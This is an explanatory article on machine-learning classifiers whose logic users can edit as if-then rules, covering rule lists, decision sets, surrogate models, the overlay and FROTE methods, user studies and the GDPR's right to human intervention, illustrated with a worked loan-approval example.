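# Machine-learning models that users can edit through readable rules: predictability, trust and the limits of local edits

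## What does it mean to edit a model through its rules?

Some machine-learning systems show their logic as if-then rules that people can edit to change what the system does. Most of these systems are classifiers, programs that put each case into one of a fixed number of classes, such as "approve" or "refuse" for a loan application, or a folder for an email. A classifier uses features, which are recorded facts about a case, such as an applicant's age, income and education. A training algorithm derives the classifier's logic from past cases with known answers, so any mistakes or outdated policies in those cases carry over into the logic.

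*User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2021) centres on the example of a lending policy that changes. A lender approves anyone who is over 30, has an income over 50k and holds a Master's degree. A classifier trained on the lender's past decisions weighs these three features along with many others. If the lender then lowers the age limit to 26, the classifier may keep refusing people between 26 and 30, because all its training cases come from before the change.

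The usual repair is to supply labelled examples, which are cases with the right answer attached. Someone goes through old applications, changes "refuse" to "approve" wherever the new policy would have approved them, and retrains the classifier. Daly and colleagues called this labour-intensive, and the alternative is to wait for enough new decisions to accumulate. In 2007, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues still described the norm, in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, as systems that let a user only mark an answer wrong or supply the right one.

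Feature weights give the user finer control. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022), an overview of the field, uses the example of EluciDebug, an email sorter that shows the words it uses to tell work messages from personal ones. A user can raise or lower the weight of each word. With labels alone, the user could mark a colleague's message about baseball as personal but could not control which words the sorter relies on.

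Editing by rule is more direct still. The user finds the rule with "age is over 30" in it and changes 30 to 26.

### Rules and the forms they come in

A condition is a single test on one feature. Daly and colleagues define it as a feature, a comparison and a value: age, over, 30. A rule joins one or more conditions with "and" and attaches an answer:

age > 30 and income > 50k and education = Masters → approve

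A rule's coverage is the share of cases to which it applies. If 80 of 1,000 applicants meet all its conditions, its coverage is 8 per cent.

A model usually has several rules, and how they fit together affects what an edit does. In a rule list, the rules are ordered and the first one that applies decides the outcome. A short list for the lender might begin with "if the applicant is bankrupt, refuse", go on to the loan rule, and end with "otherwise refuse". That last line is the default rule, which has no conditions and applies to everyone left over. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) treats it as a standard part of a rule list. A rule set has no order, so if it contained the same bankruptcy and loan rules, a bankrupt 40-year-old with a Master's degree and a good income would satisfy both and get opposite answers. Daly and colleagues call such rules conflicting, and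 assumed for their experiments that there were none.

A decision tree arranges conditions as branching questions. The lender's tree might branch first on age, then income, then education, and each path from the top to a final answer amounts to one rule. Every applicant follows exactly one path, so the rules in a tree do not overlap. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) gives this as a reason to consider trees the easier form to interpret. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) describes a rule list as a special tree in which every question leads to an immediate answer on at least one side. Trees get large quickly, though. *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (2024) points out that a complete tree with *h* levels of yes-or-no questions holds 2^*h* rules. Ten levels give 1,024 rules, which is too many for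 anyone to edit with confidence.

In some systems the rules are the model, and the program answers by looking them up. In others the model is less readable, such as a neural network, and the rules are a surrogate, a readable model fitted to imitate its answers. Fidelity is the share of cases on which the two agree. If a surrogate matches a lender's neural network on 950 of 1,000 applicants, its fidelity is 95 per cent, and a user who relies on the rules will wrongly predict the network's answer for the other 50.

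Explanations also differ in how many cases they cover. A local explanation accounts for one decision, such as "the lender refused this applicant because she is 28." A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all cases, as the lender's complete rule list does. Teso and colleagues place regional explanations between the two. A regional explanation, such as a single path through a decision tree, holds for a defined group of cases around the one in question.

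### The kinds of edit

Daly and colleagues let a user add or remove conditions, change the value or the comparison in an existing one, and change the answer. Whole rules can also come, go and, in a list, move. Applied to the loan rule, the possibilities look like this:

| Edit | The loan rule afterwards | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Change a value | age > 26, income > 50k, Masters → approve | The rule also covers people over 26 and up to 30 |
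| Change a comparison | age < 30, income > 50k, Masters → approve | The rule drops everyone it covered and takes in a different group |
| Add a condition | age > 30, income > 50k, Masters, occupation = Sales → approve | Coverage shrinks or stays the same |
| Remove a condition | age > 30, income > 50k → approve | Coverage grows or stays the same |
| Change the answer | age > 30, income > 50k, Masters → refuse | Same people, opposite answer |
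| Add a rule | unchanged, beside a new rule such as "income > 200k → approve" | The new rule may approve people whom the loan rule leaves out |
| Delete a rule | gone | Its applicants fall to another rule or to the default |
| Move a rule (lists only) | unchanged, but now above the bankruptcy rule | Bankrupt applicants who meet the loan rule get approval |

The affected cases of an edit are those whose answer it changes, which can differ from the cases the rule gains or loses. If the change from 30 to 26 brings 25 more applicants under the loan rule, but another rule already approved five of them, the edit affects 20. For many edits, a user can tell the direction of the change from the rule, since adding a condition never widens its coverage. But the number of people affected depends on who applies, which the rule doesn't show. The length of an edit doesn't indicate this number either, since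 changing ">" to "<" alters only one character but makes the rule cover an entirely different set of applicants.

### Who does the editing

The people who edit rules in this research are developers, domain experts or end users. Developers build and maintain the model. The tool in *AIMEE* (2023) is meant for them and lets them change the model without altering individual rows of training data. Across its two user studies, 23 participants read the rules correctly. Domain experts know the subject but not the software. In *RuleEdit* (2026), Lee and Teo gave therapists and health students a tool for assessing the movements of stroke patients, in which they could either relabel a case or change the thresholds in a rule. End users may have no training in either the software or the subject.

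End users may put their own reasoning ahead of accuracy when they edit a model's rules. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked 14 people at a university to write and edit rules for predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. The editor let them insert, delete and update rules, and it displayed the accuracy of the current rules. The participants also had guideline rules that were more accurate than their own, but most preferred to write rules that matched their own reasoning. One said that the more she focused on accuracy, "the less I used logic". Participants also had trouble choosing thresholds, and help with those was among their most frequent requests.

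That is a small and young group (aged 20 to 29), but the difficulty is relevant to the loan example, which is easier than most. The editor knows the number 26 in that example because it comes from a policy. An editor who has to guess what blood pressure signals heart disease is making the same kind of edit with far less information.

### From expert systems to interactive machine learning

People were editing rules in AI programs before any algorithm learned them. MYCIN, a program Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections, ran on rules that its developers got by talking with medical experts. According to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, a 1984 book chapter by the developers, they first tried a network of linked concepts, then switched to rules partly because the experts could examine and criticise a rule on its own. Their requirements for a program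 that physicians would accept, first published in 1974, included knowledge that people could modify easily, ideally without changing the code.

Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, took this further with TEIRESIAS, a program that let a physician repair MYCIN's rules without a programmer. In his worked example, MYCIN reports a wrong bacterium and misses two others. TEIRESIAS displays the rule behind the wrong answer, and the user picks out the condition that should have failed, which leads to the discovery of a missing rule. The user types in a new rule, deletes two conditions that the program has misread into it, and accepts another that the program proposes. TEIRESIAS then reruns the case to check for side effects. All three errors are gone, and the new rule has stopped one old rule from applying and allowed another, which had failed before, to apply. This was only a demonstration,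 because Davis had created the fault by deleting a rule and was also the expert who restored it.

The example shows that an edit can affect more than the text it changes. In 1986, Heckerman and Horvitz explained when this becomes a problem in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*. They accepted the claim, made by supporters of rules, that one could add or delete a rule without rewriting the others. They also agreed that the other rules would keep their meaning, as long as the rules are certain and do not contradict each other. But most of MYCIN's rules included a number for the strength of the evidence, and the argument fails for such rules. For example, a burglar alarm is good evidence of a burglary until the radio reports an earthquake, which could also have set it off. The right strength for "if alarm, then burglary" therefore depends on what else is known, so adding a rule about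 earthquakes can make the old number wrong even though the text of the old rule hasn't changed.

Large rule-based programs were also hard to maintain. XCON, which configured computer systems at the manufacturer DEC, grew to 6,200 rules in seven years, and about half of them changed every year. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that the program still performed satisfactorily but was increasingly hard to change. DEC was rewriting it in a new rule language for that reason.

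Once machine-learning algorithms wrote the rules, experts at first had little to do beyond preparing data. Interactive machine learning was an attempt to involve them again. In *Interactive machine learning*, Ware, Frank and colleagues (2000) had users build classifiers with a simple visual display. Even people without expertise in the subject often did well when a few features were enough to predict the answer, but standard algorithms did better when the answer depended on many features in combination. In *Power to the People*, Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014) still found that the technology's complexity kept model building largely in the hands of skilled practitioners. Work on explaining models then created another way to involve people, because they can also change an explanation that takes the form of a rule. Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish feedback on data, which corrects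 a model one instance at a time, from editing the logic that governs all its answers, which they describe as still underexplored.

### Two claims about rule edits

Teso and colleagues made two claims in favour of rules, and both can be tested in user studies. One is about predictability, meaning how well a user can say in advance what the model will answer. They wrote that when end users or experts modify a model's logic in the form of rules, "the expected behaviour is more predictable to the end user". They reason that editing one condition affects many cases at once, which saves the user mental effort, and that the intended consequences are clearer than those of re-weighting a feature or a training example.

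Suppose the lender in the loan example uses a model that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and approves every applicant whose total passes some threshold. If a user raises the weight on income by *d*, each applicant's total rises by *d* times their income. This gets applicants who were just short of the threshold approved, but the user cannot tell from the change alone who they are, because that depends on all their other features. When the rules are the model, changing the age cutoff from 30 to 26 can affect only people over 26 and up to 30 with a Master's degree and an income over 50k.

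This is a good argument about the edit but a weaker one about the model, and Teso and colleagues do not distinguish the two in their claim. A user may know exactly whom an edit can affect and still be unable to predict the combined result of forty other rules for the next applicant. They offered no user study in support; the one they described in the same discussion, on a Tic-Tac-Toe system with editable rules, measured how satisfied people were. They also conceded that rules from different sources can conflict and that experts find it hard to assign probabilities to rules, a difficulty close to the one Heckerman and Horvitz had described.

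They also warn that it is hard to understand a whole model from explanations of single decisions, and harder if those decisions are a poor sample. Badly distributed explanations can bias the user's view, "leading users to trust a model that for some regions has inaccurate logic". For example, a loan officer might check 20 decisions, all about salaried applicants with degrees, and find a sensible reason behind each. The model might be refusing self-employed applicants because of their postcode. Even if all 20 explanations were accurate, the officer would not know this, because none of them covered a self-employed applicant.

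Teso and colleagues regard a global set of rules as the better basis for an overall view of a model, which is hard to dispute when the model is itself made of rules. A surrogate helps less, because it has its own gaps wherever its answers differ from the model's. Closing those gaps takes more and narrower rules, which are harder to read. Teso and colleagues became more cautious about trust as they revised their paper. In the October 2022 text, they wrote that understanding a model's logic "facilitates trust calibration", meaning that people come to rely on the model where it is right and not where it is wrong. In the journal version of February 2023, they wrote only that it "has the potential to" do so.

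## What does an edit change when the rules are the model?

When the rules are the model, an edit takes effect at once, without retraining. One can also prove which cases the edit can affect.

Take a rule list and change the conditions of one rule from *e* to *e′*, leaving its answer and all the other rules alone. Every case then falls into one of four groups:

- An earlier rule applies. The case gets its answer there, both before and after the edit.
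- The case reaches the edited rule and satisfies both *e* and *e′*. The rule gives it the same answer both times.
- The case reaches the rule and satisfies neither. It passes to the rules below, which haven't changed, and gets the same answer from them as before.
- The case reaches the rule and satisfies exactly one of *e* and *e′*. The edited rule answers it in one version, and a later rule or the default answers it in the other.

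The cases whose answers change are therefore those that reach the rule, satisfy exactly one of *e* and *e′*, and would get a different answer further down the list. The same argument covers adding or deleting a rule, because a missing rule behaves like one whose conditions no case satisfies.

*Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) gives the example of a bank rule with a single condition. If the bank lowers the threshold above which a transaction is suspicious from 5,000 to 3,000, only transactions between those amounts can be classified differently.

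### Ten loan applicants

Suppose the lender uses this rule list:

1. bankrupt → refuse
2. age > 30 and income > 50k and education = Masters → approve
3. income > 200k → approve
4. otherwise → refuse

The lender changes 30 to 26 in the second rule, and ten people apply.

| Applicant | Age | Income | Master's | Bankrupt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 60k | yes | no | refuse | refuse |
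| B | 27 | 55k | yes | no | refuse | **approve** |
| C | 28 | 70k | yes | yes | refuse | refuse |
| D | 29 | 45k | yes | no | refuse | refuse |
| E | 29 | 80k | no | no | refuse | refuse |
| F | 30 | 52k | yes | no | refuse | **approve** |
| G | 30 | 210k | yes | no | approve | approve |
| H | 34 | 65k | yes | no | approve | approve |
| I | 45 | 90k | yes | yes | refuse | refuse |
| J | 52 | 40k | no | no | refuse | refuse |

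Applicants B, C, F and G satisfy the new conditions but not the old ones. C is bankrupt, so an earlier rule decides that case before the loan rule applies. G was already approved because of her income, so the edit changes the decisions only for B and F.

The edited rule alone limits who the change can affect, but a user also needs the other rules to identify B and F. This is easy with four rules, but in a long list the user has to check every rule above the edited one to know who reaches it.

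### Earlier rules hide later ones

A rule in a list can mislead when read without the rules above it. *Falling Rule Lists* (2014) presents a list that estimates hospital patients' risk of readmission, with the highest risks at the top. The first rule gives a risk of 33.25 per cent to 770 patients who have bed sores and have missed appointments. Six rules further down, a rule with the single condition "missed appointments" gives a risk of 6 per cent to 1,127 patients. This group excludes 1,398 other patients who missed appointments, because earlier rules had already assigned them risks between 18 and 33 per cent. Someone who read the later rule alone would wrongly conclude that missing appointments is fairly harmless.

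Reordering the rules can therefore have large effects even if their wording stays the same. The fourth rule covers patients with bed sores, whether or not they missed appointments, and gives a risk of 19.81 per cent to the 308 who reach it. If a user moved it to the top, it would also cover all 770 patients from the old first rule, which would never apply again. Those patients' estimated risk would fall from 33.25 to 19.81 per cent.

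Swapping two neighbouring rules can change the answers only for cases that satisfy both. In the loan example, with the age limit already at 26, moving the loan rule above the bankruptcy rule gets cases C and I approved and changes no other answers.

### Conflicts and recomputed numbers

A rule set avoids the problem of order but needs some other way to settle conflicts. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, proposed rule sets in which each rule is meant to make sense on its own. A case that satisfies one rule gets that rule's answer, and a case that satisfies none gets a default. If a case satisfies several, a tie-breaking function chooses between them. In their experiments, the function chose the rule with the highest F1 score on the training data. F1 combines precision (the share of the cases a rule covers that belong to the class it predicts) with recall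 (the share of that class the rule covers).

Because of this tie-break, an edit can change predictions outside the limits derived above. Suppose a set contains the loan rule and the bankruptcy rule, and the bankruptcy rule has the higher score. Applicant I satisfies both and is refused. The lender then lowers the age limit in the loan rule, the program recomputes the scores, and the loan rule now has the higher one. Applicant I is now approved, although he is 45 and satisfied the loan rule both before and after the edit.

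Ranking the rules doesn't remove the difficulty. Yang and van Leeuwen (2022) point out in *Probabilistic Rule Sets Ready for Interactive Machine Learning* that if rule A takes priority over rule B, B really means "B and not A". An expert who reviews the set has to consider these unwritten conditions too. Yang and van Leeuwen still defend some overlap. If too few patients have both fever and cough to estimate their chance of flu separately, two overlapping rules reflect the data fairly. A narrow rule inside a broad one can also serve as an exception to it.

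Many rule models give probabilities, and these can change without anyone editing them directly. *Information-theoretic partition-based models for interpretable machine learning* (Yang, 2024) describes what happens when someone removes a rule from such a model. Patients whom no other rule covers join the default group, and the program recomputes that group's average. In the study, one rule gave 464 intensive-care patients a 16.2 per cent risk of readmission, while the default group had 3,220 patients at 5.9 per cent. If none of the 464 satisfied another rule, deleting theirs would raise the estimate for the 3,220 patients already in the default group to about 7.2 per cent, even though the deleted rule never applied to them.

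The proof also assumes that rules test only facts about the case, not the results of other rules. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes a business system in which one rule recalculates the total when someone changes a quantity or price on an order line, and three other rules depend on the result. Switching off the first rule stopped the other three from running after such changes, although they were still in the catalogue.

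### What short, separate rules cost in accuracy

Lakkaraju and colleagues tried to keep conflicts rare from the start. Their algorithm begins with a large pool of candidate rules and looks for the subset with the best weighted total of seven scores. Two favour few rules and few conditions, two penalise overlap, one rewards having at least one rule for every class, and two measure accuracy. Finding the best subset exactly would take too much computation, so they used a search that guarantees at least two-fifths of the best possible total. The search was still slow, so Filip and Kliegr wrote a new implementation, described in *PyIDS*, that is up to several orders of magnitude faster.

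To see how each goal affects the model, Lakkaraju and colleagues removed the goals one at a time, using records covering about 150,000 patients and six diseases. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, with 50 for guessing and 100 for a perfect ranking. Overlap is the average share of patients that two rules have in common.

| Version | AUC | Rules | Conditions per rule | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
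| All seven scores | 61.19 | 12 | 3.17 | 0.09 |
| No reward for few or short rules | 63.64 | 14 | 6.88 | 0.04 |
| No penalty for overlap | 61.02 | 11 | 3.54 | 0.16 |
| No reward for covering every class | 59.28 | 10 | 3.09 | 0.01 |

Short rules lowered the score by about two and a half points, roughly the gap to a random forest, a much less readable model that scored 63.92. Keeping the rules from overlapping did not measurably lower it. This is only one dataset, but the result is good news for editing, because overlap makes the effect of an edit depend on other rules. Some overlap and gaps remained, however, and across Lakkaraju and colleagues' datasets the default or the tie-break decided between 14 and 22 per cent of cases. They describe this as infrequent, but for a lender it could mean that one applicant in five gets an answer that no single rule explains.

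### EasyMiner and its check against a dataset

In *Editable machine learning models?*, Vojíř and Kliegr (2020) added a rule editor to EasyMiner, a web-based system that learns rules from data. Users can write, delete and reorder rules, and add or remove conditions within them. EasyMiner sorts rules by confidence, which is the share of covered cases that a rule gets right, and then by how many cases support them and how short they are. Users move a rule by changing its confidence value. In one trial, Vojíř and Kliegr replaced these values with position numbers to avoid explaining confidence to the participants.

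After an edit, the user can run the whole list of rules on a chosen dataset and count the correct answers. In an example with animals, a list of ten rules classified 19 out of 20 correctly. This check catches edits that do obvious damage but misses changes that cancel out. If an edit corrects ten answers and spoils ten others, the accuracy stays the same even though 20 people get a different decision. A list of the affected cases would show these changes.

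Vojíř and Kliegr tried the editor with students and people recruited online, but reported only first impressions. Online participants tended to delete rules, the easiest operation, until the instructions asked for several edits of each kind. They also found it hard to connect the accuracy figure to their edits, partly because the editor had no easy way to undo the last step.

### Does the GDPR give people a right to edit a model?

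Vojíř and Kliegr also studied editing because of "existing or forthcoming legal requirements on the right of human intervention". The main existing one is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR. Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows them in some cases, such as when a contract requires them or the person has given explicit consent. In those two cases, the person must at least be able to demand "human intervention on the part of the controller" (the organisation responsible for the data, such as the lender), give their own view and challenge the decision.

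So the right is to have someone at the lender review a decision. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, the EU's advisory body on data protection, says in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised 2018) that the reviewer must have the authority and capability "to change the decision". The guidelines don't mention a power to change the model. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, also treats intervention in fully automated decisions as case by case.

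Suppose the lender refuses a 28-year-old under the old rule, "age is over 30", and she objects. A reviewer can approve her loan without changing the rule, but the lender will still refuse the next 28-year-old. If the lender edits the rule instead, the outcome changes for many people who never objected, and Article 22 gives her no right to demand that edit.

The closest thing to a right to edit is the right to correct inaccurate personal data. According to the Working Party's guidelines, it covers both the data used to create a profile and the resulting profile or score. But correcting one's own income on a loan application affects only that application and leaves the model's rules unchanged. The Working Party also asks controllers to test their systems regularly and use the results to improve the design. Editable rules could help a lender do that, though the lender could also retrain or replace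 the model.

The GDPR argument for editable models therefore fails legally, at least under the 2016 text. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, which Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) marks up in the regulation.

### RulesLearner: engineers edit rules for contracts

An editor can also show users which cases an edit affects. *A Study on Interaction in Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Text Analytics* (Yang, Kandogan and colleagues, 2019) describes RulesLearner, a tool built for engineers who work with text. When a user drops a condition from a rule, the tool displays examples of sentences that the rule newly covers. It can also preview how adding a rule would change the performance of the set of rules the user has already approved. A rule's own score can be a misleading guide to that change because other rules may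 already find the same sentences, just as the income rule had already approved applicant G.

The task was to find sentences about communication between the parties to a contract. A sentence counted as a match if any rule applied, and no rule could exclude a sentence. The rules therefore could not conflict and their order did not matter, which made this close to the easiest case for rule editing.

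Six engineers took part. Four started from rules that an algorithm had learned from 28,174 sentences in IBM contracts, and could approve, reject or change them. The other two wrote rules from scratch in a similar interface. One of them had about as much expertise as the first four, and the other had over ten years of experience. The test used 1,259 sentences from other companies' contracts.

| Who or what made the model | F1 on the test contracts |
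|---|---|
| Four engineers with learned rules | 0.11 to 0.55 |
| Engineer of similar expertise, from scratch | 0.22 |
| Engineer with over ten years' experience, from scratch | 0.56 |
| Neural network without human help | 0.36 to 0.44 |

Three of the four engineers did better than the comparable engineer without learned rules. But the control group was only one person, and scores varied more among the four than the difference attributed to the tool. The engineer who scored 0.11 had reached 0.78 on the training contracts, and Yang and colleagues suspect that she chose rules by their training scores. Checking edits against a dataset gives little protection if later cases differ from it.

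They also say that the engineers' models beat the neural network by 35.58 to 43.72 per cent. Those figures match the network's F1 scores, 0.3558 and 0.4372, so the comparison looks like a mistake.

### Leiden: a physician's objections to rules

In the Leiden study, the user could object to a rule but not rewrite it. Yang (2024), a different Yang from the one behind RulesLearner, used data from the intensive care unit at Leiden University Medical Center to estimate which patients would return to intensive care within seven days of leaving. About 7 per cent did. From 9,737 training patients and 550 features, the algorithm produced only five rules and a default, with an average of two conditions per rule.

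One expert from the hospital reviewed the rules and made two objections. Yang ruled out direct editing to prevent arbitrary or malicious changes, so the expert could only reject a rule and name the features that made no clinical sense. The program then removed the rule and searched the data for a new one without those features.

The expert objected to a condition in one low-risk rule about how often staff had measured the patient's platelets in the first 24 hours. The new rule replaced platelets with white blood cells and was otherwise the same. It gave the same risk of 1.9 per cent and covered 3,958 patients instead of 3,922.

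More strangely, the other objection replaced a warning with reassurance about a different group of patients. The rejected rule gave a 16.2 per cent risk to 464 patients with a high white blood cell count. Its replacement gave a 3 per cent risk to 839 patients who had no recent measurement of CRP, a marker of inflammation. AUC on the 2,435 test patients barely changed, from 0.705 to 0.704, and Yang counts this as a success because the model lost no accuracy. But a physician who had relied on the old warning would want to know that it was gone, and the AUC doesn't show that.

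Yang expected such changes to increase physicians' trust but left measuring this to future user studies. An earlier paper on the same method, *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification* (2022), also left open whether experts find unordered rules easier to understand.

### Rare cases need more and narrower rules

The Leiden model's five rules are easy to review, but about a third of the training patients satisfied none of them and got the default estimate. More precise estimates for these patients require more rules, each with enough conditions to separate a small group from everyone else. If every condition halves the number of people who qualify, a rule with five conditions covers about 3 per cent of cases.

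Rare classes are the first to be dropped when a model has to be short. When Lakkaraju and colleagues removed the reward for covering every class, the resulting set had two fewer rules and none for myelofibrosis, a rare blood cancer. A competing method that produced rule lists left out two rare blood cancers.

Long rule lists are also harder to read than they look, because each rule applies only if no earlier rule did. Lakkaraju and colleagues count the earlier rules' conditions as part of a rule's length, so the tenth rule in a list with two conditions per rule has a length of 20 conditions. In their reader study, people described the classes in a decision set far more accurately than those in a rule list.

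How much extra rules improve accuracy depends on the problem. Yang and van Leeuwen compared several algorithms on seven standard datasets. On one, Avila, their own method produced about six rules and got 54 per cent of cases right, while an older algorithm produced 360 rules and got 81 per cent right. On another, the older algorithm produced 420 rules and did worse than their method did with six. In the Leiden study, the older algorithm produced 851 rules, which also predicted readmission less well than the five rules did.

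Editing is much less appealing when a problem really needs hundreds of rules. Each edit is still predictable, but it affects few cases, and a single policy change may require many edits. If a lender has 40 narrow rules and six include "age is over 30", lowering the limit to 26 takes six edits, and missing one would leave some applicants under the old policy.

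## How can a rule edit change a model that is not made of rules?

Many classifiers contain no rules. If a lender uses a neural network, the rules that a user reads are a surrogate, and changing 30 to 26 in those rules does not change the network. Another mechanism has to pass the change on. The overlay that Daly and colleagues published in 2021 changes an application before it goes into the model. FROTE (2022) changes the training data and retrains the model, and CoExplain (2026) builds a new neural network from the user's rules.

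In a plain rule list, an edit takes effect immediately, decides every case that reaches the rule, and does not affect people who satisfy the rule both before and after the edit. Each of these methods lacks at least one of those properties.

### The overlay changes the applicant, not the model

Daly and colleagues left the trained model unchanged and put a layer of stored edits around it. They first fitted surrogate rules to the model's answers, with one set of rules for each answer. When a user edits a rule, the program stores the old rule, the new rule and a transformation, which is an instruction for altering cases that fall between the two.

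Suppose a user has changed the loan rule from "age > 30" to "age > 26", and a 28-year-old with a Master's degree and an income of 70k applies.

1. The program runs the model on the application as it stands. The model still follows the old policy and refuses.
2. The program searches the stored edits. The applicant satisfies the new conditions but not the old ones, so the edited rule calls for approval.
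3. Because the model and the edited rule disagree, the program changes the applicant's age to 31, one year above the old limit.
4. The program runs the model on the altered application and returns the new answer.

The transformation *t* must make *e′*(*x*) true exactly when *e*(*t*(*x*)) is true, where *e* stands for the old conditions and *e′* for the new ones. An applicant then meets the new conditions exactly when the altered application meets the old ones. Tightening a rule works the other way round. If a user raises the age limit in the surrogate rule from 26 to 30, the program changes a 28-year-old applicant's age to 25, one below the old limit. This margin of one is a default and can differ for each feature. For a feature without numbers, such as education, the program substitutes another of its possible values.

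The model may still refuse the 31-year-old, because it uses many features besides the three in the rule, and this applicant may have missed several loan payments. Daly and colleagues intended this, because a simple filter that approved everyone between 26 and 30 would not show whether age was the reason for the refusal. If the answer changes along with the age in the second run, age was the reason.

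But the check depends on how closely the surrogate matches the model. Daly and colleagues assumed that the limits in the surrogate rules were close to the points where the model's output changes. If the model approves similar applicants only from age 33, it will refuse this one at 31, and the edit will fail even though age was the obstacle.

### Soft and hard constraints

If the program returns the model's answer to the altered application, the edit is a soft constraint, because that answer can still differ from the one the user's rule gives. For settings such as regulatory compliance, the program can return the rule's answer instead, which makes the edit a hard constraint.

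A soft constraint has limited side effects. If the user changes only a rule's conditions, the answer can change only for people who satisfy exactly one of the two versions, because the transformation treats everyone else's application as it did before the edit. A rule list has the same limit. However, the edit is not guaranteed to change any applicant's answer.

A hard constraint guarantees the rule's answer, but it affects more people than the user intended. The surrogate rule is only a rough summary of the model's behaviour, and a hard constraint applies it to everyone who meets its conditions. For example, a 34-year-old with a Master's degree and an income of 65k satisfies the loan rule with either age limit, but the model refuses her because of missed payments. She is still refused under a soft constraint but gets the loan under a hard one, even though the user only meant to change the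 policy for people between 26 and 30.

The overlay also differs from a rule list in how it treats people who no longer satisfy an edited rule. A rule list passes them to the rules below, while in the overlay the edited rule assigns them the opposite answer. Suppose a user raises the age limit from 26 to 30. Applicant G from the earlier table, who is 30 and earns 210k, no longer satisfies the loan rule. The rule list still approves her because of her income, but a hard constraint refuses her. With a soft constraint, the program resubmits her to the model as a 25-year-old, and the model may well approve her anyway.

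### Tests of the overlay with simulated users

Daly and colleagues tested the overlay on four public datasets: tic-tac-toe (958 cases), bank marketing (45,211), breast cancer (569) and banknotes (1,372). They used no human participants and instead simulated an expert by learning a set of rules from the complete dataset. Whenever the surrogate's rule or answer differed from the expert's, the program stored the expert's version as an edit. This favoured the overlay because the complete dataset included the 20 per cent of cases that they held back for testing.

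The underlying model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. In the first experiment, the model received its training data in four slices and was retrained after each one. Soft constraints improved accuracy between retrainings and usually did better than hard ones. So when the model and the simulated expert still disagreed about an altered case, the model was usually right.

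Tic-tac-toe was the exception, where hard constraints beat both soft constraints and the model alone. A weighted sum is a poor way to represent three in a row, and the rule-learning algorithm could reproduce the game's exact rules with 99.2 per cent accuracy.

The second experiment tested whether edits could replace retraining. The model under the overlay was trained on only the first of four slices of data, while a competing model was retrained to include all four. The competitor overtook the soft constraints on tic-tac-toe after its first retraining, but going without retraining made little difference on banknotes.

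Soft constraints did worst in the third experiment, where the model had learned from only 2 per cent of the data. Moving a case across a threshold doesn't help if the model has never learned that the threshold matters. The experiment compared soft and hard constraints with active learning, in which a program selects the cases it is least certain about, obtains labels for them and retrains. Active learning ran for 20 rounds of ten cases each. It quickly overtook soft constraints, but hard constraints rapidly overtook it.

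Daly and colleagues suggested that a growing gap between soft and hard constraints could signal a need to retrain. If the model approves the applicant once her age is 31, it already has the right logic but an outdated number. If it keeps refusing applicants whom the rule approves, it may lack that logic altogether. The suggestion is plausible, but they did not test the gap as a trigger for retraining. The signal is also ambiguous, because in the first experiment the rule was wrong in most such disagreements. Someone would have to look at the disputed cases before deciding whether to retrain the model or correct the rule.

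In their overview, Teso and colleagues called the overlay a "band-aid" whose results get worse when the edits move too far from the underlying model. The idea is still in use. Lee and Teo (2026), for example, put a layer of patient-specific rules over an otherwise unchanged neural network.

### FROTE rewrites the training data

Alkan, Wei and colleagues (2022), a team that included everyone who developed the overlay, then looked for a more lasting method in *FROTE*. They pointed out that even one expert could produce many edits. A system with many patches becomes hard to maintain, and altering each input can slow its answers, so they put the user's rules into the training data.

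The user supplies one or more rules, usually by editing the surrogate's. Someone has to resolve any conflicts between the rules first. They can remove the overlap from both rules, write a separate rule for it, or ask the experts to agree. FROTE then works as follows:

1. It finds training cases that satisfy a rule but have a different answer, and relabels them. Users who don't want to change old records can have it drop these cases or leave them alone.
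2. It trains the model and measures how well the model fits both the rules and the rest of the data.
3. It selects some of the training cases that satisfy a rule. If there are fewer than six, it temporarily removes as few conditions as possible to find similar cases.
4. It creates a synthetic case between each selected case and one of its five nearest neighbours. From a 27-year-old with an income of 60k and a 29-year-old with 80k, it might create a 28-year-old with 72k. Features without numbers take the most common value among the neighbours. The new case must satisfy the full rule, and it gets the rule's answer.
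5. It retrains the model with the new batch of cases and keeps the batch only if the fit has improved.
6. It goes back to step 3, until it has used up its quota of synthetic cases or reached a maximum number of rounds.

The relabelling applies to the whole rule, not just the part that the user changed. If the lender supplies the loan rule with an age limit of 26, FROTE will also relabel applicant I, who is 45, meets all the conditions and was refused because he is bankrupt. In the rule list, the bankruptcy rule came first, so he was refused before the loan rule could apply. With FROTE, the user has to add "not bankrupt" to the loan rule, or the model will learn to lend to bankrupt people with Master's degrees.

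### The objective and what it trades off

FROTE tries to minimise a loss *J*, which adds up two kinds of error:

*J* = Σ P(rule *r* covers a case) × (average error against rule *r*) + P(no rule covers it) × (average error against the original answers)

The sum runs over all the user's rules. For cases that a rule covers, the rule's answer counts as correct even if it differs from the old data. For all other cases, the answers in the old data still count as correct. Alkan and colleagues report 1 − *J*, so that higher is better, and use the F1 score for the cases outside the rules.

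Suppose a rule covers 10 per cent of applicants. After retraining, the model agrees with the rule on 90 per cent of them and has an F1 of 0.80 on everyone else. Weighting each score by its share of applicants gives a combined score of 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.81.

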